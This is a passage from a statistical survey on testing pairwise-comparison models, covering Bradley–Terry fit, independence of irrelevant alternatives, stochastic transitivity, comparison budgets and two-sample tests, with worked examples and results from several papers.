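k ≈ C/(nε²), or about Cn/ε² comparisons in total.

The constant C is unknown. A table for n items contains about n² probabilities, but the total number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to n, so each pair needs fewer comparisons when there are more items.

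### A budget for 100 items

Suppose the win probabilities of 100 items differ from the best Bradley–Terry fit by a root-mean-square average of 0.05. With C = 1, the formula gives k = 1/(100 × 0.0025) = 4 comparisons per ordered pair, or about 40,000 across all 9,900 ordered pairs. Estimating every probability to the same accuracy takes about 100 comparisons per ordered pair, or 990,000 in total, because the standard error of the observed win share is 0.5/√k for an evenly matched pair. Estimation therefore takes n/4 times as many comparisons as testing, a factor of 25 here but only 2.5 for ten items.

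After four comparisons, the standard error of a win share is 0.25, five times the misfit, so a single pair is too noisy to show the misfit. The test instead sums an unbiased estimate of the squared misfit from each ordered pair, without needing to identify which pairs deviate from the model. If the items are about equally strong, each estimate averages 0.0025 and has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The sum over 9,900 pairs averages 24.8, but its standard deviation is only 10.2 because independent errors partly cancel. The average total is therefore 2.4 standard deviations above the value expected under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a test at the 5% level a power of about 78%. The power would be 26% with k = 2 and 98% with k = 6. For items of similar strength, C = 1 is a reasonable guess.

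The same total number of comparisons is enough for incomplete schedules. Suppose each item meets d opponents and each observed probability is off by ε. The separation distance is divided by n even when the schedule contains few pairs, so it is about ε√(d/n). The upper bound of Makur and Singh holds for every comparison graph, and substituting this distance again gives a total of Cn/ε². The 40,000 comparisons could cover all pairs four times in each order, or 20 opponents per item 20 times in each order. For some sparse schedules, fewer comparisons are enough.

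### Why no test can do much better

The proof of the lower bound constructs a departure from the Bradley–Terry model that is very hard to detect. Under the null hypothesis, every win probability is 1/2. Under the alternative, a random matching pairs each item in the first half of the field with an item in the second half. The second-half item wins each matched pair with probability 1/2 + η, and all other pairs remain even. Only n of the n(n − 1) ordered probabilities change, so the distance from Bradley–Terry is about √(nη²)/n = η/√n.

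An analyst with the list of secret opponents could pool their nk comparisons and would find the shift once kη² was well above 1/n. To measure how much harder the task is without the list, Makur and Singh use a method due to Ingster and Suslina. Take the probability of the observed results, averaged over all possible lists, and divide it by their probability when every pair is even. If this ratio is close to 1, the results hardly favour either hypothesis. Under the null hypothesis it averages exactly 1, and its variance, written χ², limits what any test can do:

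total error ≥ 1 − √χ².

Computing the variance involves squaring an average over lists, which is the same as averaging over two lists drawn independently. Only pairs that appear in both lists matter. Each of them contributes a factor of (1 + 4η²)^k for each order, so

1 + χ² = average of (1 + 4η²)^(2kB),

where B is the number of pairs that the two lists share.

At this point n drops out. Each list has n/2 pairs, and each of them appears in the other list with probability 2/n, so two lists share one pair on average, whether there are ten items or a million. The whole distribution of B is also nearly the same for all n, and bounding it gives

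1 + χ² ≤ exp(e^(8kη²) − 1).

The right-hand side depends only on kη². The number of items does not affect it, because adding items brings more comparisons but also gives every item more candidates for its secret opponent, and the two effects cancel. If kη² is at most 0.025, χ² is below 1/4 and every test has a total error above 1/2. With four comparisons in each order, this holds for all shifts η up to 0.079.

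Since η is about ε√n, the condition kη² ≤ 0.025 means that ε is at most about 0.16/√(nk). The upper bound has the same form, so the rate is known but the constant is not. With ten comparisons in each order, the proof rules out reliable tests only for shifts below 0.05, while Makur and Singh's test reaches 80% power in a large field only at a shift of about 0.30.

### Misfit in a few unknown pairs

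A large misfit can be hard to find if it affects only a few pairs that nobody suspects. Suppose 100 players are evenly matched, except that one beats a particular opponent 70% of the time. An analyst who suspected this pair in advance would need about 47 comparisons of the two players for 80% power. Without that suspicion, the analyst would have to test all 4,950 pairs, with a much stricter cut-off for each to keep false alarms rare. This takes about 170 comparisons of every pair, or more than 800,000 in total.

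A test that sums the squared misfit over all pairs needs even more comparisons here, about 1,600 of every pair, because noise from the other 4,949 pairs hides the misfit in a single pair. Pooling works well when many pairs have a small misfit, but badly when a few have a large one. If a pooled test does not reject Bradley–Terry, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model fits any particular pair, even if the test has high power against an average misfit of 0.05.

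### The same rate for margins of victory

Singh and Davidov arrive at the same rate by a different route. Their statistic for large fields is the average squared residual of the margins. Let ψ² be the average squared cyclic margin per pair, σ² the error variance, and k the number of comparisons per pair regardless of order. For normal errors and large n, their formula for the power at the 5% level simplifies to

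power ≈ Φ(nkψ²/(2σ²) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The power depends on the data only through nkψ²/σ², so the smallest detectable ψ is of order σ/√(nk).

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons are needed when the results are wins and losses. A single result between equal opponents has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a misfit of 0.05 corresponds to ψ/σ = 0.1. With 100 items, five comparisons per pair, or about 25,000 in total, then give a power of about 80%. This total is lower than the 40,000 above mainly because the calculation pools the two orders of each pair. Makur and Singh's test treats them separately so that it can also detect home advantage.

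Singh and Davidov also conclude that this statistic cannot detect cycles if the number of cyclic triads grows more slowly than the number of items. Suppose a league has ten cyclic triads that share no teams, each triad shifts its three margins by half a standard deviation, and each pair of teams meets ten times. The cycles raise the statistic by 2.6 standard deviations in a league of 30 teams, but by only 0.25 in a league of 300. An analyst who knew which 30 teams in the larger league were involved could test only those teams, and the cycles would again raise the statistic by 2.6 standard deviations.

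Their proof needs a small correction because it assumes that a triad of strength γ adds at most 3γ² to the sum of squared margins. Two triads of strength 1 that shift a shared pair's margin in the same direction together add 8, not at most 6. The conclusion still holds if the cyclic margins of individual pairs stay bounded as the league grows.

### Choices from larger sets

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, study a broader assumption. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that adding an option does not change the relative chances of choosing the existing options. If diners choose soup twice as often as salad from a menu of only those two, they must still do so after the restaurant adds pasta. IIA holds exactly when each item has a strength and people choose it from any set with probability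 proportional to that strength. For sets of two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Seshadri and Ugander prove lower bounds but do not propose a test. In their setting, each observation is a randomly drawn set and a choice from it. They measure the distance δ from IIA by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true probabilities of all possible observations and the nearest probabilities that satisfy IIA. If the sets are equally common pairs, δ is essentially the average absolute error in the win probabilities.

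Their hard case spreads the misfit over the whole table, through small shifts around loops in random directions, and has no secret opponents. Makur and Singh later used the same construction for other link functions. If all pairs are compared, detecting these shifts takes at least a constant multiple of n/δ² comparisons. Makur and Singh note that the two lower bounds scale the same way with n and k. For 100 items and a misfit of 0.05, both bounds are 40,000 comparisons, up to constant factors.

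The requirement becomes enormous if people can choose from sets of any size. Let d be the sum of the sizes of all the sets that a test must cover. If the loops are short, the lower bound is of order √d/δ². For pairs, d is n(n − 1), so √d is about n. For all subsets of the items, d is n2^(n−1), and after an allowance for longer loops the bound is of order

√n 2^(n/2) / [(log n)^(5/2) δ²].

With 100 items and δ = 0.05, this is about 10^17 choices, again up to a constant. Seshadri and Ugander conclude that a fully general test of IIA is practically impossible and that analysts should test only the sets they care about.

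Established tests of IIA mostly check for narrower departures. The Hausman–McFadden test, for example, compares the fitted model with and without one item, so it misses violations that leave this comparison unchanged. Seshadri and Ugander also cite simulations by Cheng and Long in which such tests often rejected IIA on data generated under it, even in very large samples.

A likelihood-ratio test against unrestricted choice probabilities can detect any violation, but it needs on the order of d choices, far above the lower bound of order √d. For pairwise comparisons, Makur and Singh's test reaches this bound under its own assumptions. Pearson's statistic with a simulated cut-off also reaches it, at least for items of similar strength.

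The other extreme is a schedule that consists of a single loop of n items. Seshadri and Ugander's bound for this schedule is of order 1/(n²δ²), which falls as the loop grows. They attribute this odd behaviour to a loose estimate of the distance and expect the true requirement not to depend on n. A direct calculation supports this expectation if we measure misfit by the shift in each pair's win probability. If every item in the loop beats the next with probability 0.55, the log-odds test needs about 800 comparisons in total for 80% power, however long the loop is. A complete schedule of 20 items needs about 5,000 comparisons to detect a misfit of 0.05 in every pair.

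Seshadri and Ugander suggest comparing items in a loop when experimenters can make only a few comparisons. This tests less of the model, because a loop through 20 items tests one restriction, while Bradley–Terry imposes 171 on the full table.

### Exact probabilities and a free choice of pairs

Georgakopoulos and Tyros check exact win probabilities in random triangles, and the number of triangles they need does not depend on the number of items, n. If the win probabilities must change by an average absolute amount of ε per pair to fit a Bradley–Terry model, the test needs m triangles, where m is the smallest integer with (1 − ε)^m ≤ 1/3. For ε = 0.05, m is 22.

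The proof uses a method for turning a table of win probabilities into a Bradley–Terry table. The method keeps all the win probabilities of one item, r, and adjusts every other pair so that its triangle with r satisfies the cycle condition. A triangle can be corrected by changing any one of its three pairs, and its discrepancy is the largest of those three possible changes. The method therefore changes each pair by at most the discrepancy of its triangle with r.

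For at least one choice of r, these discrepancies average no more than those of all triangles in the table. So if a table needs an average change of more than ε, the discrepancies of all its triangles also average more than ε. Since no discrepancy exceeds 1, more than a fraction ε of the triangles must violate the condition. A test that checks whether m random triangles all satisfy the condition always accepts a true Bradley–Terry table, and has at most a 1/3 chance of accepting one that needs this much change.

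Rejecting Bradley–Terry takes far less data when the win probabilities are known exactly than when they must be estimated from comparisons. Suppose 100 items are evenly matched except that each pair's win probability is 0.05 above or below 1/2, in directions that vary from pair to pair. Every triangle then violates the cycle condition, so the three exact probabilities for any triangle are enough to reject the model. But the log-odds around a triangle may sum to only 0.2, and detecting a deviation that small from real comparisons takes about 7,000 comparisons among the three items.

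The number of comparisons needed also depends on the choice of distance. Makur and Singh use a root mean square, while Georgakopoulos and Tyros use a mean absolute change. Seshadri and Ugander in effect also use a mean absolute change when pairs are equally common. The table compares the two measures for 100 items that are otherwise equal.

| Misfit | Root mean square | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|
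| Every pair off by 0.05, in varying directions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One secret opponent per item, off by 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| A single pair off by 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

The two measures agree when the misfit is spread evenly, which is why Seshadri and Ugander's bound for pairs matches Makur and Singh's rate. The measures differ by a factor of ten for the secret opponents. Makur and Singh's guarantee has to cover this case, but a test designed for a mean absolute misfit of 0.05 need not cover it.

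Georgakopoulos and Tyros also let the tester choose which pairs to examine. The rate of n/ε² applies when the comparisons cover the whole table evenly. If an analyst instead draws ten of the 100 items at random and compares only those, about 74 comparisons per pair give 80% power to detect the evenly spread misfit of 0.05. This takes about 3,300 comparisons in total, compared with 25,000 for the full table, and the 3,300 would not change if there were a million items.

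Seshadri and Ugander argue that an uneven allocation of comparisons cannot reduce the worst-case error, because the misfit may lie in the neglected pairs. This is true if the allocation is fixed in advance. If the test instead compares only a random draw of items, it will still sample a misfit that is spread evenly across all pairs, but it can miss one confined to a few pairs. For example, if 100 items are split into 50 pairs and the misfit lies only in those pairs, a random draw of ten items contains none of the 50 pairs 61% of the time.

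## Testing strong stochastic transitivity without a formula

The items may still have one regular ranking even if Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are rejected. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) expresses this idea without assuming any curve. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox that rejected every curve tested but usually did not reject SST. Failing to reject SST means little unless the test had enough power to detect violations. Power is harder to work out for SST than for Bradley–Terry, because there are no scores to fit and the ranking is unknown.

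### Sorting the table

The win probabilities can be written as a square table with p_ij in row i and column j. SST holds if the items can be ordered, with the same order for rows and columns, so that the entries never fall from left to right and never rise from top to bottom. The four-car table described earlier has this form, and would keep it if p_23 were changed from 0.75 to any other value from 0.5 to 0.875.

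| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Car 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Car 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Shah and colleagues replace each car by a group of n/4 identical ones and prove that the table stays far from every one-score model, however many items there are. In a one-score table, either p_12 is at most p_34 or p_13 is at least p_24. The true values violate both inequalities by 1/8, so any one-score fit has a squared error of at least 1/128 for each set of four cars with one from each group. The separation distance for the whole table is therefore at least 1/32 for every link function. When they fitted Thurstone's model to simulated data from such tables, its error did not shrink as n grew.

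### Estimating an SST table

Although the SST class is much larger than any one-score model, its tables can be estimated almost as accurately. With one comparison per pair, Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible mean squared error per entry lies between a constant times 1/n and a constant times (log n)²/n. For a known curve such as the logistic, it is of order 1/n, so dropping the assumption of a known curve increases the error by at most a factor of order (log n)².

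The lower bound comes from neighbours in the ranking. Suppose every item always beats all items two or more places below it. SST then allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 for each pair of neighbours, and one comparison per pair is too little to estimate it accurately. About n of the n² entries therefore have a large error, so the average error over all entries is of order 1/n.

Moderate and weak stochastic transitivity (MST and WST) are too weak for this. Shah and colleagues prove that under either condition the worst-case error stays above a fixed constant, however many items there are. For example, suppose the items are split into a top and a bottom half, all pairs within each half are even, and each top item beats each bottom item with any probability above 1/2. Every such table satisfies MST, but the n²/4 probabilities between the halves are unrelated, so results for one of these pairs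 don't help estimate another. More comparisons per pair would reduce the error.

### The cost of finding the ordering

To reach the near-optimal rate, Shah and colleagues choose the SST table with the smallest sum of squared differences from the data. Standard optimisation methods find this table quickly if the ordering of the items is known. If it is unknown, a brute-force search has to try all n! orderings, which is 3.6 million for ten items and 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty.

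Shortcuts can choose the wrong ordering. One natural shortcut is to minimise the number of upsets, meaning comparisons that the lower-ranked item won. Suppose a field consists of three groups of equal size. Groups A and B each win half their comparisons with each other, A always beats C, and B beats C 75% of the time. SST requires A to rank above B, because A does better against C. But the orderings A, B, C and B, A, C produce equally many upsets on average, so counting upsets cannot separate them. If B is placed first, the nearest sorted table is 0.083 from the true table, and a test could reject SST even though the true table satisfies it exactly.

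Sorting by total wins works in this example but fails in others. Suppose there are 10,000 items, with one comparison per pair, and two of the items have different win probabilities only against 100 opponents. One always beats those opponents and the other beats them half the time. The expected difference in total wins is 50, but its standard deviation is about 70. The difference would be obvious from the comparisons with those 100 opponents alone, so better methods try to identify the informative opponents.

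*Breaking the $1/\sqrt{n}$ Barrier* (2018) improved on the error rate of the early fast methods by sorting rows and columns in turn. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, improved the rate further with a method that repeatedly updates the evidence for ranking one item above another. The table compares the rates, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

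| Method | Mean squared error | Value for n = 1,000 | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by total wins | n^(−1/2) | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Sorting rows and columns in turn | n^(−3/4) | 0.0056 | 0.075 |
| Pilliat and colleagues | n^(−5/6) | 0.0032 | 0.056 |
| Search over all orderings | n^(−1) | 0.001 | 0.032 |

The remaining gap is a factor of n^(1/6), or about three for 1,000 items. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, report that researchers have conjectured that no fast algorithm can close it. The same conjecture proved false for a broader class, in which only the rows need an ordering and the method of Pilliat and colleagues is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For SST, fast algorithms reach the optimal rate in special cases, such as when the favourite in every pair has a win probability that exceeds 1/2 by a fixed margin. Even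 then, Shah and colleagues found their algorithm too slow to run on tables of reasonable size.

### One triple with counts

Suppose each pair among three items meets 100 times. Item 1 beats item 2 60 times, item 2 beats item 3 70 times, and item 1 beats item 3 55 times. The majorities give the ranking 1, 2, 3, so SST requires p_13 to be at least as large as p_23. The observed shares are 0.55 and 0.70. Their difference has a standard error of 0.068, so a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.013.

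This calculation holds the observed ranking fixed, but a test of SST has to try every ranking and keep the one that fits best. The likelihood-ratio statistic G² measures how much worse each restricted model fits the data than the observed shares do.

| Ranking | Fitted p_12 | Fitted p_23 | Fitted p_13 | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 4.83 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.550 | 4.03 |
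| 1, 3, 2 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 16.46 |

The other three rankings fit even worse. The best explanation under SST is that items 1 and 2 are evenly matched and item 1's 60 wins were partly luck. The test statistic is therefore 4.03.

The cut-off depends on the true probabilities. If the true p_13 is clearly the largest of the three, the observed shares will nearly always satisfy SST, so G² will be zero. If p_13 equals p_12 and both are well above p_23, G² is zero half the time and otherwise follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which makes the 5% cut-off 2.71.

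The hardest case is three equal probabilities above 1/2. The observed p_13 is then the largest with probability 1/3, which makes G² zero. With probability 1/2, G² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and with probability 1/6 it follows one with two degrees of freedom. Such a mixture is called a chi-bar-square distribution, and Toyoda's test of WST also uses one. For this mixture, the 5% cut-off is 3.82. Allowing for the unknown ranking and the hardest case weakens the evidence considerably, raising the p-value of G² = 4.03 from 0.013 to 0.045.

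A cut-off of 2.71 would reject a true SST table 9% of the time when all three probabilities are equal. The usual remedy, simulating data from the best-fitting table, does not avoid this problem. Estimates of equal probabilities differ by chance, so the fitted table rarely shows all the ties, and the simulated cut-off can be too low.

With n items, the counterpart of the hardest case is a table in which every item beats every lower-ranked one with the same probability, so all the inequalities hold with equality. It is not known whether this is the worst case for large n, and simulating the cut-off would require a new search over orderings for every simulated data set.

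### Checking triples or pooling all pairs

If no pair is exactly even, a table satisfies SST whenever each of its triples does. An analyst could therefore run the three-item test on every triple and correct for the number of tests. This avoids a search over all n! orderings of the items and shows which triples appear to violate SST.

The correction is severe, however. The 53 models in the Chatbot Arena data form 23,426 triples, and dividing the 5% error rate equally among them raises the cut-off for G² from 3.82 to about 23. With the shares in the example, G² would reach this value only with about 580 comparisons per pair.

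The test cannot reject SST when there are too few comparisons per pair. With 100 items and five comparisons per pair, the most extreme violation is a cycle in which each item beats the next 5–0. A table that satisfies SST can produce this cycle with probability 1 in 1,024, for instance if one pair is certain and the other two are even. Since there are 161,700 triples, the corrected test would require a probability below 1 in 3.2 million, so it could never reject SST, however many triples violated it.

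A plug-in test pools the evidence from all pairs. It works like the sample-splitting test of Makur and Singh, but fits a table of probabilities that satisfies SST instead of a curve. It fits the table to one part of the data and uses the rest, which again needs at least two comparisons per pair, to estimate the total squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities. The test rejects SST if this estimate is too large.

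If the true table is at distance ε from the SST class, the total averages at least n²ε², because the fitted table belongs to the class. If SST holds, the total reflects only the error of the fit. The test can therefore detect a misfit once ε² is clearly larger than the estimator's mean squared error. The last column of the table of methods gives this limit for 1,000 items, up to constants. The test could detect a distance of order 0.03 with a full search, but only distances of about 0.18 or more with sorting by total wins.

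The fitted table must itself satisfy SST. Otherwise it could fit the violations, and the test could miss them. Singular value thresholding keeps only the strongest patterns in the data, but Shah and colleagues note that its output need not satisfy SST, so it can't be used directly.

As with Bradley–Terry, pooling suits many small violations, and checking triples suits a few large ones.

### What remains unsolved

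The recent literature does not appear to contain a direct minimax test of SST, meaning one with proven worst-case error rates close to the best possible. Makur and Singh's lower bound for Bradley–Terry gives a partial answer. In its null table every pair is evenly matched, so the table also satisfies SST. The alternative gives each item one secret opponent. No ordering of the items can gather these scattered pairs into one corner of the table, so the alternative is about as far from SST as from Bradley–Terry. Testing SST therefore also requires a distance of at least order 1/√(nk).

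If k is fixed at three or more, the error bound of Shah and colleagues implies that the plug-in test with a full search reaches this order up to a factor of log n. The statistical limit for fixed k is therefore nearly known, but this test is too slow for more than a few items. It is still unclear how quickly the limit falls as k increases, whether a fast test can reach it, and what cut-off to use in practice. Incomplete schedules make testing harder, because SST restricts an unobserved pair only through inequalities.

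Toyoda lists a test for verifying SST as important future work. Its null hypothesis would be that SST fails, just as the null hypothesis of the existing WST test is that WST fails. Such a test is possible in principle because SST tables also fill a solid region, but that region shrinks quickly as items are added. If all win probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the table satisfies SST with probability 25% for three items, 0.8% for four and 0.0025% for five.

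Verifying SST would also take a lot of data. In a ranking of 53 models, the top model's 52 win probabilities must rise in order between 0.5 and 1, so neighbouring values differ by less than 0.01 on average. Confirming one such difference with 80% power takes about 20,000 comparisons per pair. Showing that a table lies within a stated distance of SST would be more realistic.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* computes the posterior probability of each transitivity class instead of testing each class separately. This avoids a cut-off at the boundary, but the probabilities depend on the prior. A prior that treated all tables of five items as equally likely would give odds of about 40,000 to 1 against SST before any data were seen. The paper instead uses a prior that shrinks the cyclic part of the table towards zero unless the data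 support it.

### Comparing two populations

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) studies a different problem in which SST also plays a role. It takes comparisons of the same items from two populations, such as two groups of voters or two seasons, and tests whether the two tables of win probabilities are identical. The tables can be identical or different whether or not they satisfy SST, so neither result shows whether SST holds.

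Suppose item i beats item j in w_ij of k comparisons in one population and in v_ij of k in the other. The test statistic is

T = (k/2) Σ [w_ij(w_ij − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + v_ij(v_ij − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2w_ij v_ij/k²],

summed over all pairs. The bracket is an unbiased estimate of the squared difference between the two win probabilities. If i wins seven of ten comparisons in one population and four of ten in the other, the bracket is 0.467 + 0.133 − 0.56 = 0.04. The squared difference between the observed shares is 0.09, but more than half of that is what chance would add on average.

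Rejecting when T is at least 11n keeps the sum of the two error probabilities below 1/3 if k is at least two and the distance ε between the tables satisfies ε² ≥ c/(nk) for some constant c. This cut-off is extremely cautious, since for evenly matched items without venues and a fairly large k, T has a standard deviation of only about n/4 when the populations are identical. In practice, Rastogi and colleagues set the cut-off by pooling the results of each pair, dealing them out again at random between the two populations, and recomputing T many times.

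The guarantee requires no assumption about transitivity, and assuming WST or MST would not improve the rate. The proof again uses secret opponents, which are now the only difference between the two populations. MST allows secret opponents, so assuming it does not help to find the affected pairs.

Under SST or a known curve, the secret opponents are no longer possible, and the proven lower bound on ε² falls to a constant times 1/(n^(3/2)k). For 100 items, the number of comparisons known to be enough is then ten times the number known to be necessary. In simulations with 20 items, the test had the same power on Bradley–Terry, SST and unrestricted tables, but a test designed for SST might still do better.

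With one comparison per pair, no test works without assumptions. The results look exactly the same whether every pair is evenly matched or every pair has a certain winner chosen beforehand by a coin toss. SST excludes most tables of win probabilities with winners chosen this way, but Rastogi and colleagues give evidence that finding a difference may still take too much computation.

Their argument relies on the planted clique problem, which starts with a random network of n points where a coin toss decides whether each pair is joined. All pairs within a small, secretly chosen group are then joined as well. An exhaustive search can detect quite small groups, but no known fast algorithm works if the group is much smaller than √n. The planted clique conjecture is that none exists.

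An SST table can contain a similar hidden pattern. Suppose √n strong items always beat √n weak ones, and all other pairs are even. This table satisfies SST, and its squared distance from the all-even table is about 1/(2n). Rastogi and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture holds, no fast two-sample test under SST with k = 1 can detect squared distances below a constant times 1/(n(log log n)²). This bound nearly matches the rate of their own test, but that test needs at least two comparisons per pair, so it cannot be used here.

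Carpentier and Verzelen find a similar gap when testing whether a table contains any signal, within the broader class that requires only an ordering of the rows. For a square table, the best possible test detects a mean squared signal of order n^(−5/4), up to logarithmic factors, while fast methods probably need one of order 1/n. They show that no low-degree polynomial of the data can detect a weaker signal, which is commonly taken as evidence, though not proof, that no fast algorithm can. Neither result concerns SST as a null hypothesis, so how hard it is to test SST remains open.

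Rastogi and colleagues use real data to compare two ways of collecting judgements. In six tasks, such as guessing ages from photographs, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either chose between two items or rated items separately. The data contain 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from ratings, covering 74 items. The test rejects equality with a p-value of 0.003, so people's ratings do not seem to produce the same win probabilities as their direct choices, although correlated answers from the same worker could make the p-value too small.

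The same test finds no change between the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons in four European football leagues (p = 0.971), but this is weak evidence of stability. Two teams meet only twice a season, and once draws are removed, many pairs have fewer than the two results the statistic needs. Home advantage may explain the unusually high p-value. Each team hosts once, so the teams are more likely to win one match each than they would be if venue had no effect, but the test's reshuffling ignores venue.

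In a third data set, 5,000 people ranked ten types of sushi, and the test found differences by sex, age and region. The test converts each ranking into pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, so the reshuffling moves whole rankings between groups.

Such a test can be useful before an analysis of transitivity, because pooling voters with different preferences can create violations. A significant difference between groups is a reason to analyse them separately.

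### A model without transitivity

Without a direct test, one can check whether a model that allows intransitivity predicts new results better than one that does not. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) model the log-odds that i beats j as m_ij, with m_ji = −m_ij and no scores. To avoid fitting noise, they keep the table of m_ij values fairly simple by limiting the sum of its singular values, which measure the strength of the simple patterns that add up to the table. Bradley–Terry log-odds, s_i − s_j, form one such pattern (a matrix of rank two), while the new model can combine several and so allows cycles.

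This restriction makes estimation possible without transitivity. For a fixed limit on complexity and a fixed share of observed pairs, the mean squared error falls as 1/√n, and Lee and Chen prove that no estimator can improve on this rate. It is slower than the 1/n rate possible under SST, but under MST or WST alone the error does not fall as n grows.

They compare the model with Bradley–Terry on professional matches in the video game StarCraft II and in men's tennis. In each case they reserve 30% of the matches for testing and use part of the rest to choose the limit on complexity.

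| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players in the training data | 1,958 | 723 |
| Share of pairs that met in training | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Correct predictions, new model | 76.6% | 65.2% |
| Correct predictions, Bradley–Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |

The log-likelihoods favour the same model in each sport, but the printed totals are hard to interpret. The tennis total for Bradley–Terry is −322,483. Giving each player a 50% chance would lower the log-likelihood by only 0.69 per match, so reaching this total that way would take more than 20,000 test matches in each of the 19 seasons. The shares of correct predictions are a safer basis for comparison.

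Lee and Chen attribute the StarCraft result to the variety of units and strategies, which can give a player an advantage over particular opponents. In tennis, they suggest, professionals must be good all round because opponents quickly exploit any weakness. Changes in skill could also explain the StarCraft result, since the matches come from several years and neither model uses their dates. The more flexible model can partly capture how strong two players were when they met, whereas Bradley–Terry gives each player a single score for the whole period.

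Lee and Chen also report that the fitted StarCraft probabilities violate stochastic transitivity in 70% of all triples of players. Their condition is equivalent to a violation of SST, so it also counts triples that have a clear ranking but too small a p_ik. The 70% figure is less striking given that 75% of triples would violate SST if all win probabilities were independent random numbers. Only 1.9% of pairs met in training, so nearly all of the 1.2 billion triples include pairs whose probabilities the model inferred from other matches. Lee and Chen do not test whether the violations exceed what estimation error would produce.

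The more flexible model's better predictions for StarCraft are good evidence against Bradley–Terry with constant scores, but weaker evidence against SST, because the comparison does not include a model that satisfies SST without following a curve. That model could also predict better on a table like the one for the four cars, in which players have one ranking but more than one relevant skill.

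## Testing whether a consistent ranking exists

A leaderboard requires weak stochastic transitivity (WST) but not strong stochastic transitivity. WST holds if the items can be ranked so that none is more likely to lose than win against an item below it. If WST fails, every ranking puts at least one pair in the wrong order. Sorting by wins or scores doesn't reveal this failure, because it always produces a list. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, note that algorithms which sort items by noisy comparisons also return a complete ranking when the true probabilities contain cycles. The ranking then depends largely on the order in which the algorithm compared the items.

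### Two opposite null hypotheses

Looking for cycles among the observed majorities is not enough to test whether a consistent ranking exists, because chance can both create and hide cycles. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models by their results in games, including the social deduction game Werewolf. Samples of 1,000 Werewolf games contained about two cycles on average, although the full data set contains none. Conversely, suppose three items form a true cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.6. If each pair meets once, the results form a cycle only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³) and are otherwise consistent with a ranking.

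The usual test takes WST as its null hypothesis, so it can only provide evidence against it. If three items form an observed cycle in which each beats the next 60–40, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 4.03. This exceeds the 5% cut-off for three items, 2.71, so the test rejects WST. If instead item 1 beats items 2 and 3, and item 2 beats item 3, each by 60–40, the observed majorities form a ranking and the statistic is zero. It would also be zero if each pair had been compared only once, with the same winners, so it does not measure how well the data support the ranking.

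Toyoda's reversed test can provide evidence that a consistent ranking exists, because its null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity (WST) fails. At the 5% level, the chance of concluding that a ranking exists when none does is at most 5%. This test and the one that takes WST as its null hypothesis may both fail to reject on the same data, which leaves the question open.

### Comparing until the answer is clear

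Haddenhorst and colleagues study a sequential version of the problem, in which comparisons arrive one at a time. After each result, the test either stops with a conclusion about whether WST holds or continues to the next comparison. It can choose the pairs or monitor comparisons chosen by another algorithm. The probability of each type of error has a fixed limit, so it makes no practical difference which hypothesis is called the null.

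The number of comparisons such a test needs depends on the form of transitivity. If p_12, p_23 and p_13 are all 0.7, the table satisfies both strong and moderate stochastic transitivity, but lowering p_13 to 0.699 violates both. A reliable test has to distinguish 0.7 from every value just below it, and the number of comparisons this takes grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that, for such borderline tables, any test with limits on both error rates needs an infinite number of comparisons on average. The result also holds for a relaxed form of strong transitivity, in which p_ik − 1/2 must be at least a fixed fraction of the larger of p_ij − 1/2 and p_jk − 1/2.

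For WST, the borderline always lies at 1/2. Haddenhorst and colleagues therefore assume that every win probability differs from 1/2 by more than a known margin h. This excludes the borderline cases of WST, but it does not help with a borderline at 0.7. With the margin, the expected number of comparisons is finite. In the worst case it is at least of order

n² log(1/γ)/h²,

where γ is the smaller of the two error limits. These results led them to concentrate on WST. The infinite bounds concern borderline tables, however, and do not rule out confirming a stronger condition when the true table satisfies it with room to spare.

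The basic test is a multiple binomial test. It identifies the favourite in each pair, with the permitted error divided among the pairs, and then checks whether the favourites form a cycle. The simplest version compares each pair log(1/γ′)/(2h²) times, where γ′ is the error allowed per pair and h is the margin. With ten items, a margin of 0.05 and error limits of 5%, this is 1,361 comparisons per pair, or about 61,000 in total. A faster version stops comparing a pair once one item has a large enough lead, which is 35 wins in this example. Reaching that lead takes about 350 comparisons on average if the favourite wins 55% of the time, and fewer if it wins more often.

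The test can be improved further because some pairs cannot affect the answer. If item 1 beats both item 2 and item 3, no result between items 2 and 3 can create a cycle. The improved test therefore stops as soon as it finds one cycle or the undecided pairs no longer matter.

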